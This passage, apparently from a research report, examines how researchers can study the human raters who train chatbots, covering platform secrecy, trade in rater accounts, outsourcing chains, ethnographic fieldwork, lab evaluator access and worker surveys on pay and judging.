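A researcher without permission to study a BPO can still find the building and meet people as they leave, but a platform has no shared workplace to visit. Joe's trainees took his course together in an office in Nairobi, then went home to work alone in bedrooms and kitchens. They called this "tasking" rather than work. They had no schedule or assigned colleagues, and rarely knew what they were working on or for whom.

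Raters can also spend most of their day waiting for work. Tasneem, a South African who worked for Toloka's platform Mindrift, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that she opened the chat service Discord each morning and kept refreshing her screen. When Mindrift announced a project called Elephant, people had to post elephant emojis to show interest, and those who were slow missed out. The Discord server had 10,000 members by July 2025. A fieldworker who sat with Tasneem for a week might often see her worry about getting work but never see her make a moral judgment.

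Projects also end without warning. On Remotasks, according to Dzieza, a task might last a few hours or several weeks, and raters could complete unpaid training and a dozen tasks, then find that the project had closed. Sometimes a rater loses access while the project continues. Mindrift blocked a Nigerian worker's account after six months, telling her she had broken a rule but never saying which one. Ethnographers usually hope to watch a group come to agree on how to interpret a word like "respectful", which takes longer than many of these projects last.

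Code names make it hard to connect one rater's account with another's. Remotasks gave its projects names such as Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project on the Telus platform called Spoofy Doo, which offered Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage for an unnamed client. Two raters who give different code names may be working for the same lab under the same guidelines. Even if they give the same name, a researcher can't tell which chatbot they trained or whether a leaked set of instructions is theirs.

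Raters talk to each other, but often in channels the company controls. A researcher who could read Mindrift's Discord server or Anna's Slack room would see announcements and questions about tasks, written by people who know that the company may be reading too. Appen, another large vendor, tells workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups, much as Outlier does.

Many raters form groups outside the platforms. Victor, a Remotasks worker in Nairobi, used WhatsApp groups to spread word of good tasks and started video calls to show others how to do new ones. Dias could investigate data work in Brazil only because she contacted workers directly and joined the groups where they sought help with their tasks. These groups are probably the closest thing platform raters have to a shop floor. They over-represent people who need help or like giving it, and much of the talk is about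 getting through tasks and being paid. That talk is still useful for studying moral interpretation, because raters who teach each other what a reviewer will accept are also teaching each other what the guidelines mean.

### The trade in rater accounts

Platforms pay different rates in different countries, which makes an account registered in a rich country worth buying. Dzieza met Kenyans who used fake IDs and proxy servers to appear to be working from elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, later went into the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts. Outlier accounts were mentioned most often, but sellers also offered accounts on Prolific and other platforms.

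The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", wanted to open an Outlier account in the Spaniard's name. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home, and used the reporters' Spanish phone number. Outlier then required a photo ID, and the reporters stopped. Felix claimed to prepare ten such accounts a day. Another seller took $70 for an account and $30 for an add-on, then demanded $50 more and delivered nothing.

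Next, they advertised as a Romanian account owner, seeking someone to do the work in exchange for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said that a Canadian owner already gave him half. Another specialized in mathematics and sent images showing project names, dates and the address of the Italian proxy he used. A third, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

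Outlier did not directly answer when asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks. It said every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who rates for Outlier told the reporters the company had begun banning many more people.

The investigation shows that a market exists and how it works. It does not show what share of ratings comes from traded accounts, and the sellers had an incentive to exaggerate. Even so, it weakens any claim about raters based on registration data. Suppose 80% of raters in Spain and 40% of raters in Kenya would choose answer B in the case of the heart tablets. If people in Kenya operate a quarter of the Spanish accounts, the figure for Spain will be 70%, and the gap between the countries will shrink from 40 points to 30.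 Nobody could tell from the dataset whether the smaller gap came from traded accounts or from a real similarity in moral views.

Traded accounts also distort the count of raters. If one person chooses B on three accounts and another person chooses A on one, the data contain a three-to-one majority for B, although the two people were evenly split. Several relatives may also share one account, so a rater who seems inconsistent may be a household. One of Dzieza's Kenyan sources ran accounts in several countries and had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria, so the recorded judgments were almost entirely ChatGPT's.

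An interviewer who recruits through registered accounts may reach an account owner who has never done the work. The person who does it has a strong reason to stay hidden, because they would lose the account if they were found out. Asking interviewees whether anyone else uses their account is worthwhile, as long as the researcher can keep the answer from the platform. BPOs have less of this problem, since a supervisor can see who is at the desk.

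### Vendors that change or disappear

A company that grants a researcher access may not keep the contract for long. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024 and said the work would go to new suppliers. When Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, it transferred much of its workforce in Hyderabad to another large subcontractor, as Ahmad recounts in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (2026). She argues that new employers in such transfers typically inherit the same controls over the work. A researcher with Cognizant's permission would have needed the new employer's permission to keep studying the transferred workers.

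Meta had used Sama since 2017, first for data labeling. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on November 9 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors.

About three dozen Sama workers labeled toxic text for OpenAI before ChatGPT's release, until Sama dropped the contract in early 2022. Their instructions, the rulings they received and their training records would be valuable to anyone studying how an early chatbot was trained to identify harmful text. Sama's liquidation puts any of these records it kept at risk. OpenAI may have copies of the instructions, but it has less reason to hold personnel files or notes from team meetings. If the workers signed and obeyed an NDA requiring them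 to delete confidential material, they have no copies either. Sama had trouble keeping track of former workers even before its collapse. A 2016 audit found that only 32% of those it sampled had completed the company's follow-up survey.

### Why there are so many layers

Critics of the industry think companies use intermediaries to avoid responsibility. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, argues that layers of intermediaries create opacity and distance companies from where the work is done. Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Rest of World, in remarks excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that when abuses come to light, the intermediaries take the blame instead of the technology companies that benefit. Google's and Meta's arguments in court fit this explanation. So does Ahmad's account of how Meta controlled work at Cognizant through Meta's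 own work software and algorithmic management, since a company that was only buying a finished service would have less need to direct the people producing it.

The ordinary commercial explanation for subcontracting is that labs need many kinds of people for short periods. Engineers and vendors told Dzieza that a lab may want thousands of annotators for some months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again. Mindrift advertises that it can supply 50 vetted cybersecurity experts. It wouldn't make sense for a lab to keep 50 such people on staff for a three-week project, but a vendor can move them between clients. Labs would probably use vendors for this reason even if they bore full legal responsibility for every rater.

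But flexibility explains only part of these chains. It gives Google a reason to hire GlobalLogic, and perhaps GlobalLogic a reason to use staffing firms, but it does not explain why workers hired through those firms earn $10 an hour less for the same job. Nor does it explain why Meta and Sama worked together for nine years, with workers at Sama's delivery center staying an average of 25 months in 2020. Fear of competitors could also explain the false names and code names, even if nobody was trying to escape liability.

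Contracts between labs and vendors would help separate the two explanations. If flexibility is the main purpose, the contracts would probably contain detailed terms on volume, notice and specialist skills. Clauses that make the vendor pay for employment claims, or forbid it to describe the lab as an employer, would suggest that the lab wants to avoid an employer's responsibilities, though many ordinary service contracts contain some version of them. Staffing records would show whether the number of raters on a project rises and falls, or whether the same people do the same work for years under successive employers.

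The timing of a contract termination can suggest a motive, but it is easy to misread. Google ended its contract with Appen a year after raters on the project, with the Alphabet Workers Union's support, won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency. To show that the raise mattered, a researcher would need to check whether Google kept similar vendors whose workers had not organized.

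The Kenyan litigation could provide a better test. If the courts hold Meta responsible for workers it never formally employed, intermediaries in Kenya will offer much less legal protection. Companies that mainly wanted flexibility would probably keep using them and accept the extra cost, while those that mainly wanted protection would probably hire directly or leave. A departure alone wouldn't show that a company had wanted protection, since Remotasks closed its Kenyan business in March 2024 without any such ruling, and work had already been moving to cheaper countries. For now, swings in demand give labs a good reason to use vendors, and the argument that a company uses them to avoid legal responsibility is strongest where it directs the work closely but denies any connection to the workers.

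## Direct fieldwork at vendors, inside companies and by working as a rater

Some vendors have let ethnographers into their offices, and a few researchers have tried platform work themselves. Searches in late 2026 found no academic fieldwork on chatbot preference rating, although some may be under way or unpublished. The closest studies cover image labeling, hate speech, search results and voice commands, and the most detailed took place before ChatGPT's release. Their findings about moral interpretation apply to preference rating only where the two kinds of work are alike.

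### An outsourcing office in Buenos Aires

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) studies an Argentine business process outsourcing company, which it calls Alamo, and three platforms where Venezuelans find work. Michel Foucault used "dispositif" to mean a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates.

One of the researchers asked Alamo for access by email. After several months the managers agreed to a meeting, where the researcher signed an NDA that mostly covered the clients' identities and details of their models. The fieldwork began in person in May and June 2019 and continued online from August 2020 to February 2021. For three projects involving images, Alamo let the researcher shadow workers and sit in on briefings, quality reviews and client meetings.

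At Alamo, much of the interpreting happened before labeling began. Each project started with what a quality analyst called a "criteria alignment" meeting, meant to get everyone thinking the same way. On one project, workers had to name the vehicles in road footage in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms, and they argued with managers over which words the client would consider neutral. Most workers said that when they were unsure of an instruction, they would go with the client's view, because the client knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. A team with this habit would probably interpret "respectful" the same way, so in the case of the heart tablets it would ask what the client finds respectful before asking what the father is owed.

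Alamo's NDA with its largest client also kept information from the workers. To train a system that spots fake identity documents, they had to photograph their own and their relatives' IDs and make altered copies. Some were uneasy, and a manager told the researchers that managers had to persuade them nothing bad would come of it without revealing too much of the client's idea. The workers were making an ethical decision about their families' documents while knowing less about the purpose than the people asking them.

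Alamo also kept records of the changes clients made to their instructions, to protect itself if a client later complained. A preference-rating vendor that does this would have a dated history of its moral rules.

Other office studies reached similar conclusions. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of observation and interviews at two image-annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*. Later researchers cite the study for its conclusion that hierarchy shapes labels more than individual bias does. Miceli also worked on the study described above, so this one is not fully independent support for it. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues observed two outsourcing centers in India, where managers tried to count everything, including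 workers' time and the quality of their work. One of the paper's four authors was at Google Research. Chandhiramowuli and Chaudhuri also studied the physical and mental demands of labeling at an AI start-up in Bangalore.

A quality score usually counts every disagreement as one error, which matters for moral judgment. A rater who thought hard about the father's rights and reached the wrong answer would be marked down as much as one who misread the prompt.

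### Platform workers in Venezuela

Miceli and Posada got no help from the platforms. They registered, completed tasks to learn how the sites worked, and asked the moderators of workers' Facebook and Discord groups for permission to post a call for participants. Between July 2020 and June 2021 they interviewed 31 platform workers by video. They did 55 interviews in total, including those with Alamo's staff, managers at other vendors and engineers who order data work.

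The researchers also collected 210 instruction documents from workers, Alamo and the internet, far more than one person would see by doing the job. But they found participants through online groups and then through those participants' contacts, so they probably missed workers without such connections.

Posada's book on Venezuelan data workers, *Platform Extractivism*, came out in October 2026. In an interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), he says a colleague's analysis of web traffic had shown a surprising amount of data work coming from Venezuela. He had funding for fieldwork in Latin America, but the pandemic forced him to collect all his data remotely in 2020 and 2021. He argues that platforms profit from economic crisis. His fieldwork predates the chatbot industry, and remote interviews can't show what a worker does at the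 screen.

One of the platforms, which Miceli and Posada call Workerhub, had tasks that required moral judgment. A worker named Gonzalo had to decide whether social media posts were hateful. He complained that the posts were rarely as simple as the examples in the instructions. As a Latino, he read "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but he believed the client would not and would mark his answer wrong. The researchers also came across a meme they considered plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to classify that sort of content as racist.

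If Gonzalo follows the client's definition, the dataset will show that a Latin American worker judged the post harmless. Anyone who later used his nationality to study cultural differences would misread the data. His colleagues wrote guides in Spanish for tasks like this one. The guides explained labels such as "hateful" and gave advice on avoiding a ban.

Clickrating, a platform that recruited workers for a large search company, offered the task most similar to preference rating. Workers saw two lists of up to eight search suggestions and chose the better list. In other tasks they compared the company's search results with a competitor's. Some workers had to sign special contracts and NDAs for these projects.

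Another set of instructions, apparently for comparing visual designs, told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion". It also told them to keep their judgments consistent, and warned that anyone who gave low-quality answers would lose their pay and be banned. Workers could be left unsure how far they could safely give their own opinion. Coyne found a similar confusion in published RLHF research.

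The comparison is limited by differences between image labeling and preference rating. An image labeler usually picks from a menu, and the client often has a definite answer in mind, while a preference rater compares two long responses, may choose a point on a scale, and may work for a client with no answer key. The Surge rater who used her own criteria had more freedom than Gonzalo. The Venezuelan findings should apply best to projects where reviewers check the choices and can cut off a rater's income.

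### Hearing what the checker hears

The anthropologist Di Wu found the same pressure among disabled annotators in China. She had spent five years managing disability programs in China's nonprofit sector. For *Good for tech*, she did 19 remote interviews and made two field trips between early 2020 and summer 2021. The annotators worked for an organization run by disabled people, which she calls ENABLE, and labeled data for a large technology company she calls AITech. Her dissertation, *Autonomy Work*, draws on 14 months of fieldwork over three years and also covers technology company staff and government officials. Wu used pseudonyms to protect people from political or economic retaliation, according to *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built* (Matsakis, 2023).

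Blind and low-vision annotators at ENABLE decided what users of voice-controlled devices wanted, often from only a short transcript without the speaker's tone. In an example from *Good for tech*, the speaker of a transcribed Mandarin phrase could be asking whether someone had declared their affection, demanding that they declare it, or asking whether they believed they felt it. A second team, mostly wheelchair users, rated sound clips. Wenbo, a member of that team, told Wu that "there is no standard", because he might find a word clear when the quality checker did not. So the annotators trained themselves to listen as the checker did, whatever they heard themselves.

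AITech's quality threshold gave annotators a strong reason to predict the checker's labels. A checker examined part of each dataset, and if fewer than 98% of the labels were right, the annotators had to redo the whole dataset. Suppose a checker samples 100 clips from each dataset, and an annotator hears 5% of all clips differently from the checker. She passes only if the sample contains no more than two disagreements. If the disagreements are independent, she has about a 12% chance of passing, so she would have to redo nearly nine datasets in ten. Even if her hearing were better than the checker's, learning to predict the checker's labels would save her a great deal of unpaid or tedious work.

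This is how the third rater in the heart tablets case came to choose answer B. The pressure on preference raters is probably weaker, though, because no lab could expect 98% agreement on questions like that one. OpenAI's cutoff for InstructGPT applicants was about 75%. A looser standard lets raters rely more on their own views, but nobody has watched them to see how much they do.

AITech changed its rules almost every week. Annotators who remembered earlier versions could better guess how checkers would interpret a new one. ENABLE's director said the annotators understood AITech's developers better than the checkers did, because checkers left more often. The annotators also met the developers weekly and sometimes got the product changed. Wu calls the program an exception. Posada told Matsakis that annotators on third-party platforms often have no way to communicate with the client. On a platform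 where projects close after a few weeks, raters may never build up the knowledge of earlier rules that ENABLE's annotators relied on.

### Scheuerman's four obstacles

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study powerful institutions as well as the people subject to them. She recognized that such institutions could turn researchers away, and that anthropologists might then have to rely less on participant observation. In 2015 Torin Monahan and Jill Fisher published practical advice on getting into secretive or guarded organizations. Scheuerman's *In the Walled Garden* (2024) applies Nader's approach to technology companies. It draws on five years of research, including three studies with 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. Scheuerman did some of this research as an outsider and some as a collaborator or temporary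 contractor inside companies.

The first of Scheuerman's four obstacles is finding participants. Appeals on social media mostly drew suspicion, while introductions from insiders worked better. Recruiting for a single study took about a year. Contract workers were the hardest to identify because most could not say whom they worked for.

NDAs then frightened potential participants. Some withdrew before their interviews, and others wanted Scheuerman to sign an NDA too, which would have made the results harder to publish. A woman who had left her company over ethical concerns had never discussed it before, and told Scheuerman, "The NDA is really the fear." These were mostly salaried professionals, who have less to lose than raters who depend on the next task for their income.

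Employees also have little reason to help, because companies reward them for releasing products. Some companies forbid them to accept payment for taking part in research. Scheuerman found that payment attracted contract workers, so raters are probably easier to recruit than employees, at least if the researcher pays them for the tasks they miss.

Scheuerman found the last obstacle, contracts and compliance reviews, the hardest to get around. Colleagues at a large technology company tried to arrange contact with its annotators and consulted several data teams and lawyers. They learned that the annotators' contracts ruled out contacting individuals or collecting information about them, including race and gender. The company would have had to renegotiate the contracts. Under such contracts, a lab might be unable to ask its raters how they understood "harmful".

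Scheuerman turned to other workers instead. A contact from a workshop led to a data production company, where Scheuerman had to spend a great deal of time with the chief executive to gain access. Scheuerman also hired freelancers on Upwork, who could not name their clients either. These observations and interviews suggest that workers' own backgrounds affect how they label identity in images, even though companies expect them to be neutral. The findings are compatible with those from Alamo, since workers may follow the client's wishes where these are clear and rely on their own experience where they are not. But outsiders cannot tell whether the freelancers' projects resembled those of the company that refused access.

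Researchers who gained access to a company could not always use the results. One company rejected a laboratory study of how moderators reacted to harmful content, because the findings might expose it to legal claims and a leak could harm it. It later approved interviews, surveys and card sorting. Another company withdrew access to data after Scheuerman had collected it, and a third study remained unpublished because he lacked permission to release it. Scheuerman advises researchers to write up anonymized notes early.

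A company's own researchers can face a milder version of the same problem. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes work on language models that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers designed the task and worked with 7 annotators inside their company and 40 from an outside firm. They could read the outside annotators' responses, but they gave their feedback in weekly meetings with an intermediary, who could choose how to pass it on. Only some of the 40 outside annotators completed the survey about their experience.

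### Taking the job

A researcher who works as a rater can observe her own reasons for a choice, which someone sitting beside her could not see. If she picks answer B because a reviewer marked her down last week, she can write that down before she thinks of a better-sounding explanation. She also learns how the training, the timer and the reviewer's comments affect her over a month.

The closest thing to such fieldwork on chatbot rating is journalism. In *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!*, Van Bergeijk (2025) describes going undercover for the Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer. A recruiter had approached him on LinkedIn because Outlier wanted talented writers of Dutch, and he took a job as a trainer helping to make chatbots more useful, friendlier and more "human". "Friendlier" is a mild moral instruction, but a single trainer can't tell from his own screen whether Dutch and American raters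 understand it alike.

Other accounts come from people who took the work for money. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, wrote questions about images and the ideal answers to them. A timer started with each task, and reviewers and auditors checked the result before it went to an anonymous client. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens such jobs to editorial work, in which trainers judge whether text is clear, accurate and natural. An ethnographer doing this work might therefore see few moral conflicts. If she finished eight tasks a day and one in forty raised a question like the one about the heart tablets, she would see about one a week.

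*Is it ethical to work in AI “content evaluation”?* is an online forum post by a rater who scored models' responses on a platform that Google operated. Some tasks involved distinguishing harmful responses from benign ones. The rater thought these might be for RLHF and might do some good, but did not know enough to be sure. A rater who can't tell whether a rating will train a model or only test it has little basis for deciding how strict to be.

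Knowing someone in the industry may not reveal which model a rater is correcting. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* is an essay by circe, a research engineer at a company that builds language models. Her friend R corrected mathematical reasoning for Outlier on projects called Cabbage Patch and Green Wizard. R wrote a question and its final answer, and a model tried to work out the steps in between. R corrected the first wrong step and the model tried again, until every step was right. circe trains models on this kind of data, but her essay doesn't identify the model R corrected. Outlier barred workers from talking to each other on the platform, and it eventually closed R's account without telling him what he had done wrong. An ethnographer working as a rater could lose access just as suddenly. R's questions also had right answers, so his experience is better evidence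 about secrecy and review than about moral choice.

A researcher who works as a rater cannot see how others rated the same answers, or whether her reviewer is stricter than most. She may never learn whether the client kept her work. She is also unlikely to be a typical rater. *Decoding Inequality 2025*, a blog post about a short trial of data tagging, compares the method to participant observation but concedes that "working" is a somewhat exaggerated word for it. Researchers differ from other raters mainly in how much they need the money. Miceli and Posada interviewed a Venezuelan worker, Olivia, who paid for her insulin with what she earned on a platform. A professor with a salary can defend her rating to a reviewer at very little risk, so her notes would record more independence than most of her coworkers could safely show.

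### Whether to do it secretly

A researcher could get around the vendor's refusal by registering as a rater under their real name without mentioning the research, but the contracts described earlier make this risky. University ethics committees also usually require informed consent. They tend to allow deception only if there is no other way to get the knowledge and little chance of harm.

There is a serious case for researchers working in secret. Companies can block research that might embarrass them, as Scheuerman found, and the public has an interest in how people teach the chatbots it uses to handle moral questions. If researchers always needed a company's permission, they would mostly study companies with little to hide. Companies are also better able than raters to protect their own interests.

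But other people would bear part of the risk. Coworkers in a project chat have not agreed to take part in a study, and the vendor could identify them by searching its records for a quoted message. A prompt may contain something private about a real user. The researcher's ratings may also be used in a product, so she shouldn't choose a bad answer to see how the reviewer responds. If the vendor discovered her research, it might monitor the other workers more closely.

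Miceli and Posada's approach in Venezuela avoids much of this. They did tasks without the platforms' support to learn the interfaces, but they asked group moderators before recruiting and let participants choose code names. A researcher working as a rater could keep a record of her own reasoning, interview raters who know who she is, and leave the project chat out of her notes. Her contract would still be a problem, and she would need legal advice before publishing. Watching coworkers who don't know they are part of a study is much harder to justify, because they already work under surveillance.

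### What labs now allow safety evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, two frontier labs gave outsiders a kind of access that ethnographers have wanted for years. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work on site. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

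OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and can redact confidential information. That right to redact could be broad, since vendors' contracts already treat rating guidelines as confidential. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow looks better for a researcher, although its value would depend on who decides what is narrow.

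Both arrangements exist to assess safety, and it is unclear whether either covers the people who rate answers. An evaluator with an employee's access could perhaps read the guidelines and learn how the lab filters ratings. But most raters work for vendors, and if a lab's contracts resemble those Scheuerman encountered, the lab's own staff can't contact them. The lab would also need the vendor's agreement and the raters' consent.

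The publication terms would need changing too. An ethnographer promises to protect her participants, but a lab that reads her draft for trade secrets might recognize a rater from the description of a single dispute. She would have to disguise people before the lab saw anything and prevent it from accessing her field notes. Redaction could also remove evidence readers need. If the lab cut the wording of a rule about hidden medication, they could not judge whether raters had followed or stretched it. Scheuerman recommends that researchers negotiate exceptions to an NDA before signing, and that company reviewers focus on anonymity and intellectual property without suppressing particular topics. For rating work, an exception could cover general moral rules and paraphrased cases but not live test items.

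Labs have a reason to admit safety evaluators, because a credible outside report can reassure governments and customers. They gain less from a study of how raters interpret "respectful", and such a study might show that the ratings don't mean what the lab assumed. That would be useful for the lab to know, and is probably the best argument an ethnographer could make for access.

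## What interviews, surveys and worker-led research show

Researchers who cannot get into a vendor's office can still question raters after work. Since 2023, unions, nonprofits and academics have surveyed or interviewed several hundred data workers. Most of what they published is about pay, hours and health. They published less about how workers choose labels, and that information often comes from remarks workers made while complaining about something else.

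### Who took part

The largest sample comes from the United States, where the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They tried the questionnaire on union members first, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Fifteen respondents also gave Zoom interviews of about an hour. The sample mixes chatbot raters with people who judge search results or write content, and the published results do not separate them.

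AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* covers work closer to preference rating. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, the reporters who investigated account trading, contacted over 200 workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50. The workers worked for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of them on language models. One man in Brighton wrote prompts and judged whether the answers were correct, concise and suitable. A worker in India compared two models' answers to the same prompt.

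Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 people in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Many were content moderators, who decide what may stay on social media. According to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 worked for firms subcontracted by Meta, 24 for firms serving ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 17 for firms serving OpenAI. The summary doesn't include a count of people who rated chatbot answers.

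Two smaller studies cover China. For *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues interviewed 16 workers, and Zhang also spent nine weeks as an intern in an annotation center. The projects they discuss involved speech, images and, in some cases, generative AI. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reports on ten interviews so far in China and Australia. Most of those workers draw boxes around objects in pictures or annotate audio, so they can tell a researcher more about how companies check labels than about moral choices.

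### How a workers' inquiry works

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. The organizers took the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 asked French workers 100 questions about their daily conditions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain their adaptation in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Between 2023 and 2025 they recruited 25 workers from ten countries, who produced 21 works.

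The organizers begin recruiting among people they know from years of contact with data workers. Candidates must do data work for a platform or BPO and have some involvement in organizing colleagues. After exploratory interviews, the organizers go through the risks, contract and consent form with each recruit. They pay €35 an hour, about what an entry-level researcher earns in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total.

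Recruits then attend group sessions on research methods and data management, and each gets an adviser, chosen partly for a shared language. They pick their own question and interview or survey their coworkers, whom they have a budget to pay. After analyzing the material, they choose a format, such as a written report, comic, podcast or film. The team disguises anyone who wants to stay anonymous, and local lawyers review each work before publication. The workers release it under an open license and use it in their organizing.

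Three Meta moderators at the vendor Telus Digital in Germany rewrote Marx's questions to fit their job and interviewed coworkers for a podcast. They named both companies despite having signed strict NDAs. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and recorded in German because their accents in English might identify them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan in Colombia, put her own name on her animated film but, after consulting her peers, did not name the platforms or their clients. To check these accounts, the audience would need to know who was speaking in the podcast and which companies the film describes.

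This method could suit the study of moral interpretation well. A rater who interviews a coworker already knows the jargon and can ask about last month's ruling on medical advice, which an outsider wouldn't know about. But so far the workers have mostly chosen other subjects. The works that Data Workers' Inquiry lists on its site deal with trauma, migrant women, payment in gift cards and the closure of Remotasks in Africa. The one closest to the subject of judging is a short film about poor training by Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student and annotator in Syria. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling* (2026), on TikTok workers in London, includes quality analysts, who could describe the checking from the checkers' point of view.

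The method also has a built-in slant. People who organize their colleagues are probably more likely than others to see a client's rule as an imposition. The project's organizers help structure and edit the works, and Miceli and colleagues admit that each intervention risks diluting the worker's own voice. They are also open about their politics, and when one recruit turned out to favor neoliberal economics, they asked themselves whether they had assumed workers would share their views.

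### What raters say about judging

Only 14% of the US respondents said their employer had made the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The question was about how companies score workers, not what the guidelines mean. A rater could understand the rule on harmful medical advice perfectly and still not know how many mistakes would get her fired.

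A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity in an interview that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw each day. Another worker, with experience on several platforms, said companies often rejected tasks without explaining why. If a reviewer rejected answer B in the heart tablets case without giving a reason, the rater could not tell whether the client disapproved of refusing help, disliked the tone or wanted a warning about crushed tablets. She might change her moral standard when the client only wanted a shorter answer.

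Rules also change mid-project. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions "back to back" and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. When rules change, a dataset can contain two standards for the same case, and anyone who later compares the ratings may mistake the difference for a moral disagreement.

Several workers describe learning to satisfy whoever checks them. A former Outlier worker, a business expert, complained that the company presented subjective projects as objective, and that reviewers without business expertise marked down the expert's answers. There was an appeal process, but managers often advised doing more good tasks to raise the average instead. When a worker follows that advice, nobody decides who was right about the disputed answer, and the worker learns only what to avoid next time.

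In China, a worker called Zimo, who had been both annotator and reviewer, told Zhang and colleagues that "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." At the centers they studied, work went from annotators to reviewers, then to quality inspectors, and finally to client-appointed inspectors. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an earlier interview study, describes three similar rounds of checking, which left accuracy at around 98%. An annotator in such a system has to predict several people's judgments. If the reviewer is strict about deception and the client's inspector cares mainly about helpfulness, the final label may not be the one that anyone involved would have chosen first.

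Yang's interviewees do not know whether humans or AI agents assess their work, and they have few rights to appeal. In the other Chinese study, client staff at the centers sometimes tested the labels with algorithms, and workers came to treat a machine's output as a possible standard of truth. In the US, GlobalLogic rater Andrew Lauzon recalled managers telling raters to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes. When raters learn to match a model's answers, their labels reflect the model's judgment but are still recorded as human.

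Time limits affect which cases raters judge. Among the 69% of US respondents who had to meet an average estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Over 60% escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while. Moral dilemmas tend to take longer to judge than spelling mistakes, so raters who skip slow tasks probably skip more of the dilemmas. The raters who do judge dilemmas may be faster, more confident or more careless than the rest, but we cannot tell which from the survey.

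Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about raters overriding their own views. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, they conclude that insecure workers put compliance with the client before their honest opinion, because disagreement can cost them money. The review cannot establish how often this happens, and its evidence overlaps with sources already discussed. Julian Posada, who studied Venezuelan platform workers, co-wrote it. Milagros Miceli, his co-author on that study, is the lead author of the paper on the workers' inquiry and helped to write Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, a later version of the Chinese study. Because of these connections, agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The American accounts, which a union and an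 advocacy group collected separately, provide more independent support.

Raters don't always feel a conflict between their own judgment and the client's. Miceli and Posada observed that the client's categories sometimes seem self-evident to workers. If a rater and her client both think a daughter is obviously entitled to an answer, the rater would truthfully tell an interviewer that she follows her own judgment. She might say the same if two years of corrections had taught her to think so. An interview alone can't show whether she already held that view or learned it from the corrections. The published results of the US survey include no estimate of how often raters choose an answer they believe is worse.

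### Findings on pay and conditions

There is much more evidence on pay and conditions. US respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for waiting. The man in Brighton told AlgorithmWatch that he had done 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months. Equidem documented more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims.

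Small differences in the US survey deserve little weight. The report calls 31% "nearly a quarter" and says 86% of respondents worry about money often or sometimes, although its figures for those two answers add up to 89%. These errors don't undermine the general finding that many of these workers are poor.

Pay incentives matter to the moral interpretation of ratings. Altiorem reports that in Equidem's study, bonuses made up as much as 70% of some workers' income, and managers could withhold them as discipline. Someone paid that way has a strong reason to give the answer the checker wants. But a researcher can't infer from a low wage that a particular rating was insincere.

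### What refusals do to the numbers

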